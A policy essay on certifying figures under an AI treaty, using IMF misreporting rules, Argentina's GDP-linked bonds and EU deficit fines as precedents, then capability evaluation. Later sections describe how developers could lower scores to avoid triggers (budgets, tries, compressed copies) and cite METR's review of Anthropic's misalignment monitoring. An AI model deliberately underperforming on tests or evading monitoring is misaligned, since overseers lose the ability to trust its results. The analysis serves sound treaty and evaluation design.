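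The 2018 censure of Venezuela appears to still be in force. The IMF must announce Board decisions under this procedure, as it did when it lifted Argentina's censure, but its April statements on Venezuela do not mention any such decision.

The censure had little to do with Venezuela's return. It had been in place for almost eight years, and cooperation resumed only after other governments accepted a new administration. The dispute over which government to recognize, rather than the missing data, had also cut Venezuela off from its reserves.

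A compute treaty would need a rule for disputes over which government is legitimate, because data centres keep running during them. The treaty body could continue to publish its own estimate of the country's compute. It could also arrange visits with whoever controlled the data centres, without recognising them as the government.

### Too slow for compute

If a country's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be up to four times as large by the end of the letter stage and about 13 times as large after the 34 months that expulsion might take.

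Argentina's 64 months would be hopeless. A country with 10,000 H100-equivalents when the Board found a breach would have about 1.3 million when it lifted the censure, because

10,000 × 2.5^(64/12) ≈ 1.3 million.

Growth may well slow over five years. But even if the stock doubled only every two years, it would be more than five times as large by the end.

A treaty body could work much faster, because a disputed chip count is a narrower matter than a country's system of price and growth statistics. If it allowed two weeks for enquiries, two for talks with senior officials, two for a reply to a formal letter and four for a decision, the process would take ten weeks. At the same growth rate, Norvia's 520,000 H100-equivalents would become about 620,000 in that time.

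Short deadlines increase the risk of punishing an honest state. Norvia might need more than two weeks to collect shipping records from several countries and prove that some chips had gone elsewhere. The treaty could suspend deliveries of new chips from the date of the letter until the decision. Norvia's total would then stop growing, so the treaty body could give it more time to find the records. If Norvia proved to be right, the treaty could compensate it for the missed weeks of deliveries by letting it order those chips first.

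### Penalties against powerful states

Losing access to IMF loans is a serious threat to a country that may soon run short of foreign currency, but it means little to the United States or China, which do not depend on them. Countries that have stopped borrowing may still want the option. Argentina, for example, took a record loan from the IMF in 2018, twelve years after paying off its last one.

Losing votes would matter more to a rich country than losing access to loans, but that penalty is harder to impose. A ban on loans appears to need only a simple majority of the Board's votes, because *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (IMF, 2016) does not list it among the decisions that need more. Suspending a member's votes requires 70% of the total voting power. Expelling a member requires a majority of the IMF's governors, who must together hold 85% of the voting power.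 Each of the 191 members appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, so at least 96 governors would have to agree.

The United States has roughly a sixth of the IMF's votes. This gives it a veto over major decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. It can therefore block the expulsion of any other member, which requires 85% of the votes.

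Suspending the United States itself would take 70% of the votes. To block it, the country would need more than 30%, which means adding 13% to 14% from allies to its own share. If it lost, it could not vote on its expulsion, which could come up six months later at the earliest. China has a much smaller share of the votes and would need more help. In practice, other members would be very reluctant to suspend either country, because the IMF would lose much of its money and influence if one of them left.

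The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes. If these also covered penalties, neither country could lose a case about its own chips. Negotiators could bar states from voting on their own cases, but the two countries might then refuse to join. They might more readily accept a rule that let them keep their vetoes over thresholds and new duties, but automatically applied penalties from an agreed list once an independent panel had found a breach.

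### What a compute treaty could withhold

The most obvious penalty is to withhold new chips, because this directly limits the quantity in dispute. If suppliers stopped deliveries to Norvia, it would still have at most 520,000 H100-equivalents a year later, unless it built or smuggled more. With normal growth it would have 1.3 million. Suppliers would need to keep accurate sales records anyway, so the treaty body could check fairly easily whether they were obeying the ban.

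This would work against most countries but not the strongest. A ban might persuade China to invest even more in its own chips. American chip designers rely largely on factories in Taiwan, which could in theory refuse to supply them, but Taiwan depends on American military support.

Restricting market access might have more effect on the United States. Its cloud companies sell computing services worldwide, and other treaty members could stop their own companies and public agencies from renting American data centres. The lost sales would hurt the companies that own most of the chips, giving them a reason to press their government to settle the dispute. However, the customers would suffer too, since many have no comparable supplier at home. Governments would probably be more willing to ban new contracts than to force anyone to cancel existing ones.

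Under a treaty, inspectors could also withhold permission to train. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve large training runs. If China left chips off its register, American inspectors could refuse to approve its runs until it declared them, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to the United States. This is the only penalty discussed here that either country could impose on the other without needing anyone else to vote or give up trade. It could halt training in the country's largest data centres, which are much harder to hide than undeclared chips, but it would not stop secret runs on those chips.

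Either government could invent a dispute about chips to hold up its rival's research. The other would probably refuse approvals in return, and the treaty could collapse within weeks over an accusation that nobody had checked. To prevent this, a refusal based on a disputed register could lapse after, say, 30 days unless the accusing state had shown its evidence to the independent panel and the panel had found reason to investigate. The accused state could end the refusal sooner by letting inspectors into the site in question.

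## Attaching treaty obligations to a reported figure

Most of the figures that governments send the IMF have no automatic consequences. If a country overstates its growth by half a percentage point, IMF staff may give it worse advice, but its rights and duties stay the same. Under a treaty with tiered obligations, a similarly small error could determine whether a state had to admit inspectors. The state's officials would also know exactly how far they had to misstate the figure to avoid inspection.

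### Loan conditions

The IMF comes closest to attaching treaty obligations to a reported figure when it lends. It pays out most loans in instalments, and a borrower normally has to meet performance criteria before drawing the next one. These are measurable conditions, such as a ceiling on government borrowing or a minimum level of central bank reserves. Each criterion has a test date, and a technical memorandum sets a deadline for reporting the figure.

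Under IMF rules, a borrower must formally declare before drawing an instalment that it met each criterion at the latest test date for which data are available, or that the IMF has waived the ones it missed. If the figures for a later test date are not ready, it must declare that too, which it can do only until the reporting deadline passes. A borrower that is unable to produce a figure therefore risks losing its instalment, whereas in ordinary surveillance the capacity defence would excuse it.

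The IMF adopted guidelines on false reports by borrowers in 1984, but the problem became serious only in the 1990s. Several countries then borrowed on the basis of false information, some deliberately and some through negligence, according to *Carrots and Sticks*, a chapter of the IMF's own history. The guidelines, which appear in the IMF's *Misreporting and Noncomplying Purchases in the General Resources Account*, apply when a country has drawn money it was not entitled to because the IMF wrongly believed it had met the conditions, which can happen without anyone lying. The Board must then either grant a waiver or require early repayment, a choice it now faces with Senegal.

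The IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5* sets a narrower test for whether the borrower has also breached its legal duty to report. The borrower must have reported that it met a criterion it had missed, or that it missed the criterion by less than it did. The IMF must also have acted on the report, by paying an instalment or completing a review of the loan. For example, if a government has to keep its deficit below 100 and reports 95 when the true figure is 103, the report is a breach if the IMF then paid the next instalment. If the true figure is 98, the report is wrong but not a breach under this test, because the government still met the criterion.

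A compute treaty should not excuse errors just because they leave a state in the right tier. Suppose the threshold is 550,000 H100-equivalents and a state reports 300,000 when it holds 400,000. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the treaty body would expect the state to cross the threshold in about eight months, but it would cross in about four.

### Argentina's growth-linked securities

Argentina once made billions of dollars in payments depend on a single statistic. In 2005 it restructured about $94 billion of defaulted debt, and creditors gave up roughly three quarters of what it owed them. The government expected the economy to grow by about 3% a year, but some creditors expected 4.5% or 5% and thought Argentina could afford to pay more. According to the High Court of Justice's *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), Argentina offered them securities that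 would pay extra if the economy beat its forecasts. It issued a second batch in 2010.

The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms of Argentina's GDP-linked securities. The contract set a GDP benchmark for each year from 2005 to 2034. Argentina had to pay for a given year if GDP was above the benchmark and had also grown faster than the benchmark, until total payments reached a cap. Holders then shared 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the benchmark. A difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point in reported growth could therefore determine whether they received the full amount or nothing.

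Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, published the GDP figures, and the country's economy ministry calculated the payment. The ministry's calculations were binding unless it acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or made an obvious error.

Argentina paid about $10 billion in total, but nothing for 2009 and 2012, when it reported growth of 0.85% and 1.9%. The securities gave the government a reason to understate growth, yet by Coremberg's estimate INDEC overstated it heavily between 2007 and 2012. The government may have thought the political benefits of a boom were worth the payments. For 2008, official growth was 6.76%, well above the benchmark of 3.30%. INDEC later recalculated that year's growth with newer methods and got only 3.10%, which would have been too low to trigger a payment if the benchmark had stayed the same.

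### How a new base year affected the 2013 payment

INDEC measured GDP in 1993 prices, using that year's methods and estimates of the economy's structure. From 2011 the IMF pressed INDEC to modernise, mainly because the IMF thought the old methods overstated GDP. Argentina promised to publish figures with a newer base year by 31 March 2014.

Argentina was on course to owe a payment under the old series. INDEC's monthly activity index, which closely tracked GDP, showed growth of 4.91% for 2013, according to an earlier ruling in the same case, the High Court of Justice's *Palladian v Republic of Argentina* (2020). But on 27 March 2014 INDEC switched to 2004 prices, and it never published the full-year figure in 1993 prices. The new methods raised the estimated size of the economy by about 27%, even without counting inflation, but put growth in 2013 at only 2.93%. This was below the 3.22% benchmark,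 so Argentina announced that it owed nothing.

The contract had a formula for this situation:

adjusted benchmark = original benchmark × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices).

Argentina argued that it should calculate the fraction once, from 2012 figures, and apply it to every year. All the benchmarks would rise by the same proportion, so the required growth would stay at 3.22%. Four investment firms argued that the fraction had to use each year's own figures. With growth written as a multiplier, so that 2.93% becomes 1.0293, the test for 2013 would then be

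growth in 2004 prices > benchmark growth × (growth in 2004 prices ÷ growth in 1993 prices).

Growth in 2004 prices appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so Argentina has to pay whenever growth in 1993 prices exceeds the original benchmark. If the monthly index was right, the adjusted benchmark for 2013 was 1.0322 × 1.0293 ÷ 1.0491 ≈ 1.013, or growth of about 1.3%.

| Method | Growth in 2013 | Growth required | Payment due |
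|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prices, no adjustment | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| 2004 prices, one adjustment (Argentina) | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| 2004 prices, yearly adjustment (investors) | 2.93% | About 1.3% | Yes |

Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring as finance secretary, also thought Argentina should pay. In 2014, after leaving government, he put the required growth at about 1.38%.

### What the London courts decided

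The High Court ruled for the investors in April 2023 and ordered Argentina to pay all holders about €1.3 billion for 2013. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2024. That October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported.

No court decided whether Argentina had rigged the figure. The investors also accused Argentina of bad faith, but they had already won on the wording of the contract, and the judge thought it undesirable to rule on such a serious accusation against a state without needing to. Argentina could point out that the IMF had demanded the new base year and set the timetable.

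The Court of Appeal's reasoning about timing is more useful for a treaty. Argentina had the data to publish the 2013 figure in the old prices and could have introduced the new series a year later, but it would then have owed the payment. The judges accepted that a government could choose the cheaper of two legitimate dates out of self-interest, provided it did not act arbitrarily or for an improper purpose.

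The investors' method removes that temptation, but it requires Argentina to keep calculating GDP in 1993 prices for as long as the securities last, possibly until 2034. Experts on both sides agreed that no statistical office had ever kept such a series going after changing its base year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had already suggested in 2004 that governments issuing such securities could keep calculating their old GDP series. That same year, the economists Borensztein and Mauro proposed a simpler method, fixing a date after which revisions no longer affected the payment.

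A compute treaty would have the same problem whenever the treaty body updated its formula for converting chips into H100-equivalents. Suppose a new formula raises a state's total from 500,000 to 600,000. With a threshold of 550,000, the state would move up a tier without installing any chips. If the treaty body multiplied the threshold by that state's own ratio of new total to old, 1.2, the threshold would rise to 660,000 and the state would stay in its tier. But if it did this for every state, the new formula would never change any state's tier, and every statistical office would have to maintain a conversion table for obsolete chips. The treaty body could instead publish both totals for a year, then switch every state to the new formula and a single new threshold on the same day, so that no state could choose a convenient date.

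### Evidence that governments bend figures

Governments have a similar incentive when aid depends on income. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and low-interest loans to poor countries, bases eligibility partly on whether income per person is below a cut-off. Galiani, Knack and colleagues found in *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (2016) that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59% after a country rises above the cut-off, because other donors tend to cut their aid as well. A country that received aid worth 10% of its income would be left with about 4%.

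In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) examined whether governments understate income to stay eligible for aid. They studied the distribution of reported incomes per person around the cut-off, and reasoned that governments dependent on aid would be the most tempted. If nobody manipulates the data, about as many reports should fall just below the cut-off as just above it. Thirty just below and ten just above would look suspicious. Other economists have tested for such bunching and found no evidence of manipulation, even though the incentive is large.

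Such tests can easily miss manipulation. The World Bank converts each country's income into dollars, divides it by population and adjusts the cut-off every year, so a government can't aim for a point just below it. A cautious government would report a figure well below the cut-off, where it would not stand out. Bunching would not prove dishonesty either, because many poor countries use old base years that leave out growing industries, as Nigeria did until 2014, and this makes their incomes look low even without manipulation.

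In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official GDP with night-time light recorded by satellites. For the same 10% increase in light, a typical democracy might report 3% growth and a typical autocracy 4%. If nothing else explains the difference, the autocracy is probably exaggerating. Martinez found this pattern even after allowing for many other differences between countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

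In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap was wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. The last result suggests that governments exaggerate less while a higher reported income could cost them aid. But countries that lose eligibility are also changing in other ways. If their growth shifts towards offices and services that give off little extra light, honest reporting could produce part of the same gap. The method also estimates an average across many countries, so it cannot show that any one government lied.

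A treaty body would have too few states for either test, and two states could easily fall just below a threshold by chance. Its staff would have to examine each case, for instance by asking why a state retired 20,000 chips in the week before the reporting date.

### Checks and fines in the European Union

The European Union (EU) also attaches consequences to official statistics. If a member's deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, the other members can declare the deficit excessive and demand cuts. Twice a year, each government reports its deficit and debt to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat assesses the reports and supplies the figures the EU acts on. If a government has broken the accounting rules, Eurostat can amend its figures. Eurostat's role is much closer to certification than anything the IMF does in a yearly consultation.

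Eurostat's checks were too weak to stop Greece from understating its deficit. When the new government corrected the deficit forecast for 2009, the figure rose from 3.7% of GDP to about 12.5%. In 2010 the EU gave Eurostat stronger powers to examine the accounts behind a government's figures. A regulation that took effect in December 2011 then allowed the Council of member states' ministers to fine a eurozone country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, either deliberately or through serious negligence.

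The fine starts at 5% of the misreported amount. The Council of the European Union can raise or lower it, up to 0.2% of the country's GDP. The Council fined Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018. Spain's fine was the first of its kind, according to The Himalayan Times' *EU fines Spain $21 million for fudged deficit figures*. The amounts below come from the Council's *Council Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2015) and its *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) on Austria.

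| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Region responsible | Valencia | Salzburg |
| What it left out | Health spending | Financial transactions, including losses on derivatives |
| Misreported amount | €1,893 million of deficits | €1,192 million of debt |
| Starting amount (5%) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |

Valencia's auditors had warned about the missing spending every year. Spain sent Eurostat the false figures in March 2012 and told it about the missing spending seven weeks later. The Council cut the fine to a fifth of the starting amount because the error had little effect on the national deficit, one regional body was mainly responsible, and Spain had corrected the figures quickly and cooperated. Austria's statistical office knew of a possible problem in December 2012 but did not tell Eurostat for ten months. The Council still cut Austria's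 fine by more than half, partly because the transactions were complex.

Spain challenged its fine, arguing that it had only revised provisional data, which EU rules allow, and that the error had not disrupted the EU's work. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017). A false figure can lead to a fine even if it is provisional and has no effect on any decision. Confessing and cooperating can reduce the fine but cannot undo the breach. This standard is much stricter than the IMF's test for borrowers, and it would suit compute better, because the treaty body could penalise a false figure before the state reached a threshold.

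The fines are a weak deterrent. Spain's fine was 1% of the spending it had left out, and the Council imposed it more than three years after the false report. The legal maximum would have been about €2 billion. Both countries were negligent and the fault lay with regional bodies, so neither case tested the rules against a national government that lied on purpose.

The same formula would set fines far too low for compute, because a government might be willing to pay them to keep inspectors out for three years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues implies a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 70,000 hidden chips would be worth about $2.2 billion. The starting fine would be $109 million, and a reduction like Spain's would lower it to $22 million.

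### What the treaty body would have to certify

IMF economists can work with both the government's growth rate and their own. But a treaty has to place the state in one tier, so somebody must issue one official number. Suppose Norvia, the invented country, has now declared its military and leased chips and reports 520,000 H100-equivalents. It already admits inspectors because it is above the first threshold of 500,000. At a second threshold of 550,000, its companies would also need permission before starting large training runs.

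A certificate for Norvia might put its total on 31 March at 520,000 H100-equivalents under the current formula, with a 95% chance that the true number is within 10% either way. The treaty body would have to build that range from its sources of error. Suppose undetected sites could change the total by 8%, chips in transit by 5% and wrongly identified models by 3%. If these errors are independent, they combine to

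√(8² + 5² + 3²) ≈ 10%.

If Norvia's officials were skewing all three figures in the same direction, the errors would add up to 16% instead. The treaty body should therefore use the smaller range only after testing the figures against evidence that Norvia does not control.

The certificate also needs a cut-off date for evidence, perhaps 30 April for a total on 31 March. Information that arrived later would count towards the next quarter's certificate. Without a cut-off, a state could delay a decision for months by sending in another batch of shipping records. Revisions can be large enough to matter. Argentina's growth estimate for 2013 fell from 2.93% to 2.3% in a revision two years later.

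An honest revision should affect only future obligations. If an operator's late return raised Norvia's reported figure from 545,000 to 556,000, its companies would need permission for new training runs from the next quarter. If Norvia had hidden the chips, the treaty body should backdate the change, and inspectors should review any large runs the companies had started in the meantime. The IMF deals similarly with loan instalments that a country should not have received. This approach is harder to apply to compute because a company can't give back what it learned from a training run.

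As with grading data, the people who certify a figure need to be separate from those who negotiate with the state. Argentina's contract lacked this separation and let the debtor calculate its own payment. The EU divides the work better, with Eurostat checking the figures, the European Commission (the EU's executive) investigating suspected manipulation, and the Council deciding on the fine. Even so, three of the four investigators in the Spanish case had taken part in Eurostat's earlier visits. The Court accepted this because the Commission, not Eurostat's staff, controlled the investigation. A treaty body could avoid the complaint by using different people for visits and investigations.

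### When the error range includes the threshold

Norvia's true total could be anywhere from 468,000 to 572,000, so the certificate does not show whether it has reached 550,000. The treaty needs a rule for such cases, and someone will bear the risk of error under any rule.

| Rule | Result for Norvia | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Use the central figure, 520,000 | Lower tier | Norvia and the other states, depending on which way the error goes |
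| Use the top of the range, 572,000 | Higher tier | Norvia, which may face duties it should not have |
| Use the bottom of the range, 468,000 | Lower tier | Other states, because Norvia may escape duties it should have |
| Send inspectors to count before deciding | Undecided for now | Norvia bears the cost of the count, and other states bear the risk of waiting |

Using the central figure is simple and treats honest errors evenly, but it gives states the clearest incentive to cheat, because a state with 560,000 chips would need to hide only about 2% of them to benefit.

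Using the top of the range gives Norvia a reason to improve its data. If it let inspectors verify more sites and reduced the error to 5%, the top would fall to 546,000 and Norvia would stay in the lower tier. Using the bottom of the range would instead reward a government for keeping vague records. A state with a 10% error would enter the higher tier only when its central figure reached about 611,000, while a state with a 30% error could reach about 786,000 before entering it.

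Negotiators could also decide by probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that Norvia holds more than 550,000. Suppose that wrongly leaving a state in the lower tier does k times as much harm as wrongly putting it in the higher one. The higher tier is the better choice when

0.13 × k > 0.87,

or when k is more than about 6.7. Governments that fear a secret training run might well accept a ratio of ten, while those worried about their own industries might put it at two. They would have to agree on the ratio before they knew which states it would affect. The calculation also assumes that Norvia's figure is honest, and the chance would be higher if it had a habit of underreporting.

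For a state whose total is growing quickly, the choice of rule mostly affects when it enters the higher tier. At 2.5-fold growth a year, Norvia would go from 520,000 to 550,000 in about 22 days. A state with a 10% error would enter the higher tier about 80 days earlier under the strictest rule than under the most lenient. But a state that deliberately stopped at a reported 540,000 could stay in the lower tier indefinitely under the lenient rule or the central figure, and states that do this are the most likely to be hiding chips.

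The rule should therefore depend on the duty. Reporting more often or admitting inspectors is a fairly light burden for an honest state, so the treaty could impose these duties as soon as the top of the range reached the threshold. Needing permission for large training runs is a heavier burden, so the treaty body should do a count before imposing it. Norvia already admits inspectors, so they could start at the sites with the largest uncertainty. Its companies would not start new large runs until the inspectors had finished, and the treaty should set a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that slow inspections could not hold up an honest state. If the range still included the threshold after the count, Norvia should enter the higher tier, since it would be in the best position to produce the missing records.

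## Certifying AI capability figures

A capability figure measures how well an AI system performs a class of tasks, for example by the share of a set of programming problems it solves. Negotiators could base a treaty's tiers on capability instead of compute, since governments mostly worry about what an AI system can do. But a capability figure would be much harder to certify than a chip count.

### A figure for a model

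A country's compute is the sum of the compute in its data centres. Test scores can't be added this way, because two models that each solve 60% of a test do not solve 120% of it between them. The obvious national figure would be the score of the country's best model, so a government could falsify the figure by hiding that one model. When Norvia, the invented country, hid 13% of its chips, its reported total was 13% too low. If it hid its best model, it could report the score of a model that was a year out of date.

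A model is also a file that its developer can copy to another country in hours. The developer may have its headquarters in one state, train the model in a second and sell access to it in many others. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download them. The treaty could attribute a model's score to the developer's home state, which can order the developer to submit the model for testing. That rule would miss a state whose armed forces had downloaded a foreign model and improved it.

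The party being tested can also change the result. A developer can train its model on the test questions or choose test settings that favor the score it wants. Companies usually want high scores because they help sell the product, but a treaty that imposed obligations above a certain score would give companies a reason to want low ones.

Outsiders can test AI models that are on sale, much as economists checked Argentina's prices on supermarket websites, but not those that companies keep for internal use, which may be stronger. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including internal models raised one estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, an AI company, from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

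### How evaluators produce a score

Suppose a treaty puts a state in a higher tier once a model from one of its companies solves 70% of a set of long software tasks. Evaluators have to make at least six choices before they have a score to compare with that threshold.

| Choice | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Easy tasks raise it, and so do tasks that the model saw in training |
| Prompt | Clear instructions raise it, and refusals to answer lower it |
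| Tools | A search engine or the ability to run code usually raises it |
| Computing budget | A larger budget raises it, especially on long tasks |
| Number of tries | Counting the best of several tries raises it, and requiring every try to succeed lowers it |
| Grading | A lenient grader raises it, and a strict one lowers it |

The computing budget is usually a cap on the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Long tasks hit the cap first, so a low cap lowers scores most on the tasks that matter most. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated computer network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. No model it tested completed the exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the institute raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens. If that means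 models completed a quarter more tasks, a model could score 58% with the small budget and 72% with the large one. A state could then stay below the 70% trigger by testing with the small budget.

The number of tries matters even more. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given try and the tries are independent, it scores 60% with one try per task, 94% if one success in three tries is enough (1 − 0.4³), and 22% if all three tries must succeed (0.6³).

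When a system's results vary between attempts, the result to count depends on the treaty's purpose. A criminal who can try a cyberattack a hundred times needs only one attempt to succeed, so a treaty concerned with misuse should count the best of several tries. A hospital needs a system that is right every time, so a treaty concerned with accidents should count the worst.

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers that have no single correct wording. A grader may favour some models' style, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions cannot remove this error. On three of the four benchmarks in the paper, two graders with 30 questions gave a more reliable result than one grader with any number of questions.

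The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model's true score is 80%. With n questions, the chance selection of questions gives the score a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 40/√n percentage points. Suppose each grader's favouritism adds an error of 3 points, which j independent graders reduce to 3/√j. The combined error is

√(1600/n + 9/j).

This comes to about 3.03 points with one grader and 10,000 questions, and 2.92 with two graders and only 400 questions.

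Even with perfect grading, a short test gives an imprecise result. In an example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions would probably be between 74% and 89%, so a second model that answered 87 correctly might be no better. To halve the range, evaluators would need about four times as many questions.

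### How tests age

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. If the best score on a test rose by three points a month, a three-month-old figure would be about nine points too low.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains why such tests stop distinguishing between the leading systems. Most capable models soon solve the easier questions, so only the hardest ones still separate those systems, and eventually the models solve those too. UK AISI's set of short cyber tasks had nearly reached this stage in 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved the longest tasks almost every time. UK AISI could therefore show that the models handled 12-hour tasks, but not how much longer a task they could handle. If a trigger had been set at 24 hours, the test could not have shown whether the models had reached it.

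Statisticians have a similar problem with consumer prices, because a basket of goods from 2004 poorly reflects spending in 2026. They replace the basket and use a period when they have both indexes to link the old one to the new one. A treaty body could likewise give an old and a new test to the same models. If the trigger was 70% on the old test, and a model that scored 70% on it scored 40% on the new one, the trigger would become 40%.

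The link is weaker than it is for prices, because models have different strengths. Another model that scored 70% on the old test might score 48% on the new one, which would imply a different trigger. Argentina and its creditors spent years in court over a similar choice about how to link two series of gross domestic product. The treaty body should name the models and the formula for the link before anyone sees the new scores. It could also estimate the difficulty of each question, using the statistical methods that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

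Tests also become less reliable when their questions leak into training data. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have been trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Price indexes don't have this problem, because including a product in the index doesn't lead shops to lower its price.

### A shared manual

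Compute has no agreed manual, but capability testing has had the start of one since July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to choose tests, write prompts, set budgets, check AI graders against human ones and record the results. The network's members are government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

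Much of the manual's advice leaves the decision to the evaluator. Evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but they may prompt each one differently to find the best it can do. They should justify and report their settings. That is sensible for research, but under a treaty, two honest institutes could both follow the manual and one could score a model above 70% while the other scored it below. The treaty would have to fix the minimum budget, the number of tries and the tools, and let the treaty body's own evaluators go beyond those settings if they suspected a model could do better.

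Evaluators who adjust their prompts until the score stops rising may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The manual therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions widens the margin of error. If an evaluator kept 125 of 500 questions for the final score, a model scoring 70% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, compared with 4 points on all 500. A treaty body would therefore need a much larger stock of questions than most researchers do.

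The manual also leaves out the tests that a treaty would need most: tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either. The network plans guidance on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the whole product people use as well as the model inside it.

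China is not a member of the network. The IMF can cite the System of National Accounts because countries of every kind use it. Beijing would hardly accept a trigger that it had no part in defining. Some American work favours tailored assessments over a single standard. NIST's draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps each organisation design tests for its own needs. This suits a company buying software, but results from tailored tests are hard to compare between countries.

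### Metadata and the right model

IMF members that join its publication standards describe how they produce each series. For a capability score, the equivalent would be a record of every choice in the table above, plus the date, the version of the test and the exact version of the model. ISED recommends publishing most of this, along with error ranges and any ties between the evaluator and the developer. It would withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer could train on them, and any methods that could help criminals. Governments and trusted institutes could see more than the public.

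Certifiers need to take special care over which version of a model they test. According to NAAIMES, the same model may perform noticeably differently depending on which company runs it for customers, for example because one company has compressed it to save memory. A developer that wanted a low score could submit a compressed copy.

Scher and Thiergart identify three conditions for one state to believe the results of a test on another's model. The evaluators must have the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the test must measure what matters. Some recent chips have a secure mode that would help with the first two. It runs only code that both sides have approved and reveals only the result, so the developer's model and the evaluators' questions stay secret. The evaluators could also check that the model's parameters matched those in the version the developer uses.

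The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cautions that some governments could probably break this protection. The protection also does nothing to meet the third condition, because evaluators can run a poor test on the right model in complete secrecy.

### Reviewing the evaluators

A review based on the IMF's Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) would examine the organisations that do the testing. The framework's dimensions, from integrity to accessibility, apply fairly easily to them. Assessors would ask who pays the evaluator, who can end its access, whether it keeps complete records of each test, and whether the developer can delete passages from the evaluator's report.

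The independence of outside evaluators is disputed. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done much of the outside review of Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. Government institutes would solve part of this problem, but an American institute might be lenient towards an American company if a high score brought treaty duties.

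Assessors of AI evaluators would have one advantage over the IMF, because anyone with access to a model can repeat a test, while nobody can rerun last year's inflation. The treaty body could send the same model to three institutes without telling them one another's results. If they reported 55%, 62% and 71%, it would know that their methods could not support a trigger at 70%, even if their documentation looked good. This would avoid the main weakness of the DQAF, which checks practices but not results.

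### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's work with developers in 2026 comes closest to an Article IV consultation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests showed the model couldn't do the research in question. An outside assessor could thus confirm a claim the developer had failed to support, but only by collecting its own evidence.

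In October, METR's staff had less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or edit the review but did neither. The company had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. When they compared the internal report with the public one, they found that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. But they could not confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk. IMF staff face much the same limits when they have only a government's own figures.

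METR had far better access for an assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress on an index of model capabilities had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

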